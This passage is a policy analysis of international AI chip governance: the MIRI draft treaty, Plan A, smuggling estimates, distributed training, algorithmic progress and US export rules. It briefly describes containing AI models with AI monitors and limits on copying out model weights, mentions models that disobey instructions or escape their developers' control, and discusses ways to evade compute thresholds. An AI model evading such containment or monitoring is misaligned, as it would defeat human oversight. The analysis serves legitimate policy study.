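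Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must also slow research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. Their draft restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train dangerous models outside monitored sites, for example across many small clusters
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

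Officials would classify each restricted topic as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

To enforce this, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They acknowledge that a completely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which an intelligence agency could easily miss.

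### Who would run it

An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the regime. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The council would act only by consensus, so the United States and China would each have a veto. A country that suspected another of hiding chips could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. No other country would have this protection. The council could also amend the treaty for every member without the agreement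 of the rest.

The veto makes challenge inspections much less useful against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The draft partly compensates by keeping inspectors at declared sites and giving both governments everything the technical body learns. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers and forbids members from interfering with one another's spy satellites. These measures might expose a secret American or Chinese data centre, but they wouldn't give inspectors access to it.

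Members would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors couldn't verify. The draft also permits, but doesn't require, technology that would let the council disable chips remotely. Because the council acts by consensus, neither government could use this power on its own. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option in which each country could permanently shut off the other's clusters, but leave it out of the draft.

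### Staying out and leaving

Countries that refused to join would struggle to obtain AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would allow almost no sales to them. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but whose status China disputes. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

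The draft authorises force against any country, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. A member could act alone, without the council's prior approval, though the council would review the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate, but the country under attack may be a non-member that has made no such promise.

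A member could leave with 12 months' notice. It would first have to hand over its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go further than any precedent they could readily find. They want to avoid a repeat of what North Korea did when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on building weapons. The right to withdraw is therefore a weak safeguard for sovereignty, because a government that used it wouldn't regain the freedom to build advanced AI.

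The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). World leaders might add other conditions, such as protection against mass unemployment.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign such a treaty now. They sketch a gradual route that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, then adds yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems, and later binding limits.

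### Plan A

Plan A is a story with policy supplements, not a legal text. It describes year by year what might happen if the American government made consistently good decisions about AI and every other government behaved realistically, which includes cheating when it benefited them. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The most complete short account is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text.

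In the scenario, the United States proposes joint regulation in the late 2020s because it fears losing control of AI but doesn't want to fall behind China. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie is an improvement. The agreement has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. It has three parts:

1. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they comply.
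2. The governments find the chips that already exist, by locating large data centres and tracing the rest through sales records.
3. They move almost all of these chips, old and new, into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country can audit the other.

According to Alexander, the plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That figure comes from modelling that the forecasters disagreed about, and they remain very uncertain. Companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5 per cent would still be 300,000, enough to train Grok 4 in about seven weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. Even if China had only 15 per cent of the total and hid 1.5 per cent of that, it would have 45,000 hidden H100-equivalents.

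The plan allows that a hidden project could do harm, but assumes it would be slow. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the hidden project has. The forecasters calculate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would give the legal projects time to make AI safe first. The estimate would be far too optimistic if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence with little computing power.

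The whitesites also depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Alexander expects monitoring equipment to be ready in one to two years, and discloses that he has recommended grants to organisations developing it. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into chips to take two to five years, so their draft begins with on-site inspectors.

### A ceiling that rises

Under Plan A, the two governments would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same time and rate in both countries. In the early 2030s, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train increasingly capable models inside the monitored data centres. In the mid-2030s, the governments would pause development when models are about as capable as the best human experts, and use these models to work on alignment.

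A capability ceiling limits danger more directly than a cap on FLOP, but it is harder to enforce. An inspector can work out beforehand how much computation a run will use. But someone generally has to train and test a model to find out whether it exceeds a capability ceiling, and by then it may already be dangerous. Plan A relies on containing the models. Other AI systems watch their actions, guards search people who enter and leave, and internet connections are so slow that copying a model's parameters out would take decades.

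Astral Codex Ten reports that people everywhere would have access to the new models. That access would have to be through a service, because publishing a model's parameters would defeat the containment. Plan A therefore rules out new open-weight models near the ceiling.

Other countries would join as observers without a real vote. In exchange for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth AI produced. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" but not strictly necessary, because he thinks no other country could do much with AI on its own. In the MIRI draft, too, most countries would be bound by rules that only the United States and China could change.

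### How the two plans differ

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades | Slow progress, and use expert-level AI to make superintelligence safe |
| Threshold | Approval above 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | A ceiling on capability that rises over time |
| Who inspects | An international technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | American and Chinese auditors |
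| Who can switch chips off | Both governments together, if they adopt the technology | Either government alone |
| Research barred | Better training methods, training outside monitored sites, better AI chips | No general ban on sharing ideas, but deliberate limits on progress in algorithms |
| How it ends | No fixed date; both governments agree to lift the limits | Aligned AI takes over some powers of government around 2040 |

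Under Plan A, either country could stop a violator's chips without the violator's agreement, though each would have to trust the other not to abuse that power.

The plans differ most on research. Plan A requires companies to publish their ideas about AI, so that outsiders can check how they train their models. The AI Futures Project still wants to slow improvements in algorithms, and in its scenario most progress comes from additional chips. Relying on chips makes sense if the main worry is a covert project, which could copy a published algorithm but not 100 million chips.

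In an online discussion of the plan, one critic objected that open publication could spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict the most advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and to station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could secretly use it. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from terrorists and smaller states, but it wouldn't make the two governments trust each other.

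The AI Futures Project also includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which it takes seriously and thinks might even be better than Plan A. The project still prefers to move faster, partly because it doubts any agreement would last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Hiding a dangerous project will also become easier as chips and algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues respond to such arguments by saying that a short pause might not be enough and that relying on AI to solve alignment would be an irresponsible gamble.

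Plan A ends with governments giving AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other powers that could wreck the agreement. They would do this once researchers are very confident that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040. Humans would continue to make everyday policy. If the researchers were wrong about alignment, it is hard to see how anyone would take those powers back.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half of a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but gives them no procedure for making decisions. If American officials thought a new model was safe and their Chinese counterparts disagreed, someone would have to decide whether the ceiling could rise. The MIRI draft does have a procedure, which keeps the existing rules in force unless there is consensus, so either government could prolong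 the halt indefinitely. Deadlock would be a bigger problem for Plan A, which needs the ceiling to keep rising for alignment work to finish before the agreement breaks down.

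## Whether monitoring would prevent catastrophe, and whether less would do

Premise 2 makes two claims: that worldwide monitoring of AI chips would substantially cut the chance of catastrophe, and that nothing less intrusive would do as well. Courts often judge claims like these when a government restricts people's rights in the name of safety. In Germany, Canada and many other countries they apply a proportionality test, which has three parts:

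1. Suitability: the restriction must serve its aim.
2. Necessity: it must go no further than needed, so the government has to choose a milder measure if one would work about as well.
3. Balance: it must cost less than it gains.

Suitability and necessity match the two claims in premise 2. A restriction can be suitable without working perfectly, but premise 2 requires more than suitability, because the danger would have to fall *substantially*. Balance depends on how much extra weight irreversible harm deserves, the subject of premise 4.

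### Chips that have already gone missing

The concentrated supply chain mainly helps inspectors track chips not yet made, and this advantage should last for some time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that new chipmaking methods have historically taken decades to mature.

Rapid growth in chip sales would also shrink the share of computing power that a registry misses. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued and a registry recorded every new chip from today, the older, unregistered chips would make up only about 6 per cent of the world's AI compute after three years. But a secret project's needs depend on the number of chips rather than their share of the world's total, and the number of unregistered chips would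 still be large.

Smuggling into China gives the best evidence of how many chips can disappear from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. It combines two calculations:

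- The diversion estimate starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. The result is about 530,000.
- The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the open market. The result is about 700,000.

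The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses. The detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, and the researchers had to allow for vendors selling from 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Other estimates vary widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million B200 chips or 2.1 million older H200s. Either would exceed Epoch AI's upper limit, but the conversion assumes that the power figure covers only the chips, not the rest of the servers.

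But Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson puts it at less than 0.5 per cent, citing recent court cases. This estimate isn't very persuasive, because court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors discovered. Trade records also suggest a larger problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

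In one data centre, 660,000 H100s could train another Grok 4 in about three weeks. The same chips could be split into 880 clusters of 750, each of which could break the MIRI draft's training ban in under six weeks.

But a treaty regime might lose fewer chips than the export controls have. The American agency that enforces those controls has very few resources, as Transformer points out. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople, who want the sale to go through, often do Nvidia's in-person checks, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. American and Chinese inspectors who distrusted each other would have much better reasons to look carefully.

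Chips smuggled into China also may not be hidden from the Chinese government, which could order their owners to register them. It would be harder for Beijing to convince Washington that it had registered them all. Barnett worries that governments would stockpile chips before a ban, and that they would refuse to open military data centres even if they had nothing illegal to hide.

Without China's cooperation, a regime would also miss the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that export controls on chipmaking equipment hinder Chinese production by making large-scale manufacturing more expensive, and that unreliable software for Chinese chips is another obstacle. These obstacles may not last. Huawei expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips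 Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Tracking only American chips could also persuade foreign customers to buy Huawei's instead.

### Training over many sites

AI chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers have traditionally kept them in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to spread them out. Large cloud companies can link their own data centres, or volunteers can pool smaller machines over the internet. Training over the internet would be harder to police, because linked data centres are still large enough for inspectors to find.

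Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that slow connections make it difficult to train models over the internet. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second. If home computers trained a model with 671 billion parameters and exchanged full updates after every step, the run would take about 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo lets each machine train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results, so the machines need about 500 times less bandwidth. Sending less precise numbers reduces the bandwidth needed further.

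These savings make training less efficient. Spreading a run over eight sites is about as bad as losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computation as training in a single data centre.

The largest training runs over the internet so far have used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Their compute has been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, a protein-simulation project and the largest volunteer computing project ever, peaked at the equivalent of only about 6,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

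This is reassuring if a regime only needs to stop frontier-scale training. It is much less reassuring under the MIRI draft, because the largest training run over the internet has already reached 60 per cent of the draft's limit. Folding@home, at its peak speed, would have passed that limit in five days.

A volunteer project has to recruit publicly, so it could hardly stay secret. A government could use the same methods secretly with its own chips. Forty-seven clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to avoid registration, have about as many chips as a single cluster of 750. With Epoch AI's efficiency penalty, they would take a little under three months to reach the ban's threshold. The draft would treat them as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were being used together.

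Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the registration threshold, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he accepts that a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic. According to Ansari, frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Ansari also cites a more sceptical critic, Mueller, who describes AI compute as "just distributed computing". Mueller argues that governing it would require control over distributed computing in general, which he considers unrealistic. That seems too pessimistic about the next few years, because volunteer networks are still far from the frontier, but he may eventually be right.

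### Better algorithms

Better algorithms make unmonitored chips more useful. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years a training run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 × *r*^*t* FLOP today.

Nobody knows *r* very well. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same capability with different amounts of computation. It finds that the computation needed fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but describes this method as quite unreliable.

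The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the computation needed to reach it, and fits a line to show how quickly that requirement fell. The median line shows a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement gives 60-fold. But the researcher expects only about a 20-fold fall in the coming year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 200-fold.

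| Yearly fall in compute needed | After three years, 10^24 FLOP matches today's | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches Grok 4 | Years until it matches a run 100 times larger than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3×10^25 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6-fold | 2×10^26 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 16-fold | 4×10^27 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | 2×10^29 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it could cause a catastrophe, so Grok 4 is only a yardstick, and the last column uses a run 100 times larger. Even on this assumption, a fixed limit would last between two and a half and ten years, so a government that counted on having decades could be making a serious mistake.

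Past rates of algorithmic progress may overstate how fast algorithms would improve under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a few major changes account for most of the efficiency gains, and that these changes help large training runs far more than small ones. Over a decade, algorithmic efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, but several thousandfold at the scale of leading models in 2023. Some of the measured progress therefore came from developers building larger models, which a cap would prevent.

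This evidence is only suggestive. The experiments used no more than 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. The article's best guess for the overall rate is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 50-fold.

Better data probably explains much of the progress too. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, which was trained this way, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training computation. Under a halt, imitation could let developers reproduce today's best capabilities with much less computation, but it probably couldn't take small models far beyond them, because there would be no stronger model to imitate.

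Some models perform better when they spend longer working on an answer. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this makes limits on training less useful and reduces the need for one huge data centre. A regime might then have to monitor the running of models as well as their training. Barnett notes that this may be manageable if only large, already monitored clusters have enough computing power to reach dangerous performance.

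### Why monitoring chips leads to restricting research

The MIRI draft restricts research to keep its thresholds useful. Governments could instead lower the thresholds every year or two, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. This approach would fail completely if a single gaming computer could eventually train a dangerous model.

Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of capability would fall tenfold a year without restrictions, but only twofold with them. It would then take nine years, instead of less than three, before a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4.

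Critics see this as a defect in the whole approach. Regulating chips appealed because they are easier to control than algorithms, yet the regime works only if governments control algorithms too. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is less sweeping. It accepts compute thresholds for deciding which companies should disclose their plans, but argues that they would probably be ineffective for any regulation that imposed real costs on developers.

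Supporters can reply that the restrictions only have to slow research, not stop it. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI research, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But governments that refuse to open military data centres to inspectors may also keep them out of classified laboratories. And if AI systems learn to do AI research, interviewing human researchers will be much less useful.

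So monitoring passes the suitability test, but only for a limited time. It could make secret frontier training much harder for perhaps several years, though probably not for decades without restrictions on research.

### Evaluators and audits

A milder approach is to monitor the developers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to have outside evaluators embedded in its operations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

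Embedded evaluators could find that a model helps to design weapons or disobeys its instructions, which a chip inspector would miss when verifying how much computation the model took. Using them doesn't require any foreign government to admit anyone to its territory. But testing is still an immature science, and Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain hard to verify. Evaluators also need to be sure that the model they test is the one the company uses.

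The main danger embedded evaluators don't address is a project that never invited them. A pledge by Anthropic does not bind a secret government laboratory or a competitor that refuses to take part. A company under pressure could also withdraw its pledge.

Mandatory audits would fix the last of these problems and extend scrutiny to every known developer in a country. Scher and Thiergart accept that domestic regulation could be enough, at least in the short term, if export controls preserved the American lead and very strong security stopped anyone from stealing models. This seriously challenges premise 2, although export controls also intrude on other countries.

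With domestic auditing alone, a foreign developer could catch up. One critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates that the United States is perhaps eight months ahead of China, and isn't sure whether that lead will grow or shrink. If American auditors delayed a dangerous model by a year, China might build it first. Barnett argues that almost any sustained restraint therefore needs international verification. Domestic auditors could also miss a secret project at home, because they can only audit developers they know about. A chip registry would help them find the others.

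### Threatening sabotage

Countries could also rely on deterrence instead of inspection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting its training runs with a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, by bombing its data centres. Each country would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation.

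Deterrence doesn't require a treaty or an international agency, but it does not seem less intrusive, since sabotage, unlike inspection, happens without the target government's permission. The strategy also needs a lot of monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their data centres more transparent to one another and to know reliably where advanced chips are, partly by building location checks into them.

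The remaining danger is that a government might mistakenly miss a dangerous project, or attack a harmless one and start a war. The critic of Plan A makes a similar point about that plan's threat to destroy chips. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who rarely agree. As algorithms improve, the targets will also become smaller and harder to find, so deterrence has the same long-term weakness as chip monitoring.

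### Defences against misuse

Governments could also focus on harmful uses of AI. Companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests, verify their customers, and protect their models from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these safeguards to screening by firms that make DNA to order, which can reject orders for known pathogens.

Unlike every other measure discussed here, physical safeguards like DNA screening work regardless of how much computation a model takes. A DNA company can refuse to make a smallpox gene without knowing which AI system, if any, helped the customer. Safeguards inside a model do little against someone who can train an unrestricted one, and better algorithms will make training one affordable for more people.

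Even excellent defences against terrorists wouldn't prevent a company from losing control of its own AI system, which is the danger that worries Barnett and Scher most. Such defences also wouldn't stop a government from using AI to dominate its rivals or its citizens.

### Monitoring only the largest data centres

This is the strongest alternative, because it keeps much of the benefit of worldwide monitoring while leaving almost everyone alone. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Aguirre favours a narrow scheme of this kind, as do Heim and colleagues. Such a scheme does not remove the danger from a smaller, hidden cluster, so its value depends on how much more a lower threshold would achieve.

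If inspectors ignored data centres with fewer than 10,000 H100s, a cluster just below that limit could escape inspection. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform about 3.5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 7 per cent of the computation used to train Grok 4. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell threefold a year, such a cluster could match Grok 4 in two and a half years. If it fell tenfold a year, that would take 14 months.

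The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips is 625 times lower. In principle, this would delay the same hidden project by almost six years at the threefold rate, or nearly three at the tenfold rate. Those years could be extremely valuable if researchers used them to make AI safe.

But the calculation assumes inspectors could find every cluster above the limit. Scher and colleagues aren't sure inspectors could find one with 1,000 chips. If they couldn't, the lower limit would reduce the size of a hidden cluster only from 10,000 chips to 1,000, and the delay would be about two years at the threefold rate or one year at the tenfold rate. A government would have to open thousands of small sites to inspection for this modest gain.

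Whether worldwide monitoring is *necessary* therefore depends on the aim. The milder measures, even in combination, would not be enough to halt frontier AI everywhere for decades, because a determined government could evade all of them. The full regime might fail too. If the aim is to supervise the leading developers and gain a few years, mandatory audits, defences against misuse and an agreement to inspect the largest data centres could achieve much of it, and registering every 16-chip cluster is hard to justify.

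Governments could start with the milder measures and tighten them if the danger grows. Barnett favours a similar approach, with inexpensive preparations now that would let governments restrain AI later. But he classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so the longer governments wait, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be.

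## American chip controls that reach into other countries

The United States already controls what happens to many AI chips abroad without a treaty. Its export controls determine who may buy the most advanced chips, and in November 2026 it extended them to foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. These measures are much narrower than worldwide monitoring, because they mostly target China and don't limit what American companies build at home. But they already legally bind companies in countries that had no say in them.

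American export law still applies to a product after it leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, can require a licence to export a chip, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. If a foreign company builds one of these chips into its own server, the controls cover the server too (National Law Review, 2026).

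### Buying chips and renting them

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its limits on selling chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review licence applications for certain lower-performance chips case by case and start from a presumption of denial for anything more powerful, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The lower-performance chips that Nvidia can apply to sell include the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. President Trump said that 25 per cent would be paid to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences.

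Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them in other countries, and Malaysia became a popular place to do so. People in the industry estimate that Chinese customers use about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, just below the threshold of an older American rule that required a licence if a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre's computing power.

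### The November 2026 rule

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, before the public could comment, because it is an "interim final rule". Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The rule applies when a data centre anywhere outside the United States gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. This is a measure of a chip's maximum speed:

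TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 750 of them reach the threshold. About 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips are enough, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The companies in question have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

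For a company that supplies chips to a foreign data centre, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The supplier asks whether any of the data centre's customers come from the listed countries. The data centre should check who owns its customers, directly or indirectly, and the supplier should keep records of those checks.
2. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Otherwise, the law presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.
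3. If the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to these companies, the supplier needs a licence. BIS decides each application individually.
4. If no licence is necessary, the supplier still has to warn the data centre that it may need one later.
5. If the data centre later starts renting that much computing power to a listed company, its operator must get a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips.

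Splitting the work between data centres doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS adds together those that share computing work. Using an intermediary doesn't either, because a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as giving the Chinese company access. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, like those of online shops and social media companies. It doesn't cover anything that generates text, images or software.

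Data centres that already served these companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. After that, those without one risk losing access to American chips.

A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted. Sending advanced chips to any of these countries now requires a licence, whatever the chips will be used for. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the buyers, the chips and their destination. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the country enforces its export controls and how closely it works with American officials. BIS can also add countries to the list.

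The rule covers clusters far too small for frontier training, since 750 H100s would need decades to match Grok 4's training run. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now repealed, would have let companies export more than twice that amount in a small order without a licence. The low threshold makes more sense as a way to hold back Chinese AI companies generally than as a way to prevent catastrophe, because 750 chips are useful for running models and training small ones.

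Most of the monitoring is paperwork. These steps don't require chips to report their location or inspectors to examine computations, so a data centre operator could lie about its customers, or a shell company could deceive an honest operator.

### Whether BIS had the authority

Congress may not have given BIS the power to do all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the agency regulate exports, but BIS used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate such rentals. WilmerHale infers that BIS believed it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law.

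In the November rule, BIS tries to avoid the problem by regulating what happens to the chips rather than the rental service. The rule treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", which seems like a stretch, since in ordinary English nothing has been transferred. The 90-day requirement looks even weaker because, according to WilmerHale, the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a data centre would break by continuing to serve its existing Chinese customers.

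In an earlier comment to BIS, CSET had suggested a different legal route, through the agency's controls on what "U.S. persons" may do. But it advised against controlling cloud access at all, arguing that this would encourage customers to use foreign suppliers, speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and leave the United States knowing less about Chinese AI. CSET expected little demand from Chinese companies while the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world remained small. Judging by Malaysia, demand is now substantial, so the benefits of a control are probably greater than CSET thought, though the drawbacks it described are still plausible.

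The agency's announcement also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Congress could settle the legal question by passing a law, and Nvidia says it would support one.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software would verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

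TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the data centre's servers that reads operating data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the software also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. The software works with the older generation that includes the H100 and H200, but without the attestation check, so its evidence about those chips is probably weaker.

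Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the world's total. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations during an audit. It also hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Until Nvidia provides these details, it's hard to know how much smuggling the requirement will prevent.

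Under this arrangement, a data centre in Thailand would report to an American company so that American officials could audit it. The Thai government has no role, even though the chips are on its territory. The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to stop anyone diverting them to countries such as China. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The department could choose between tracking and inventory monitoring, which would give it a lot of discretion over how intrusive the system becomes.

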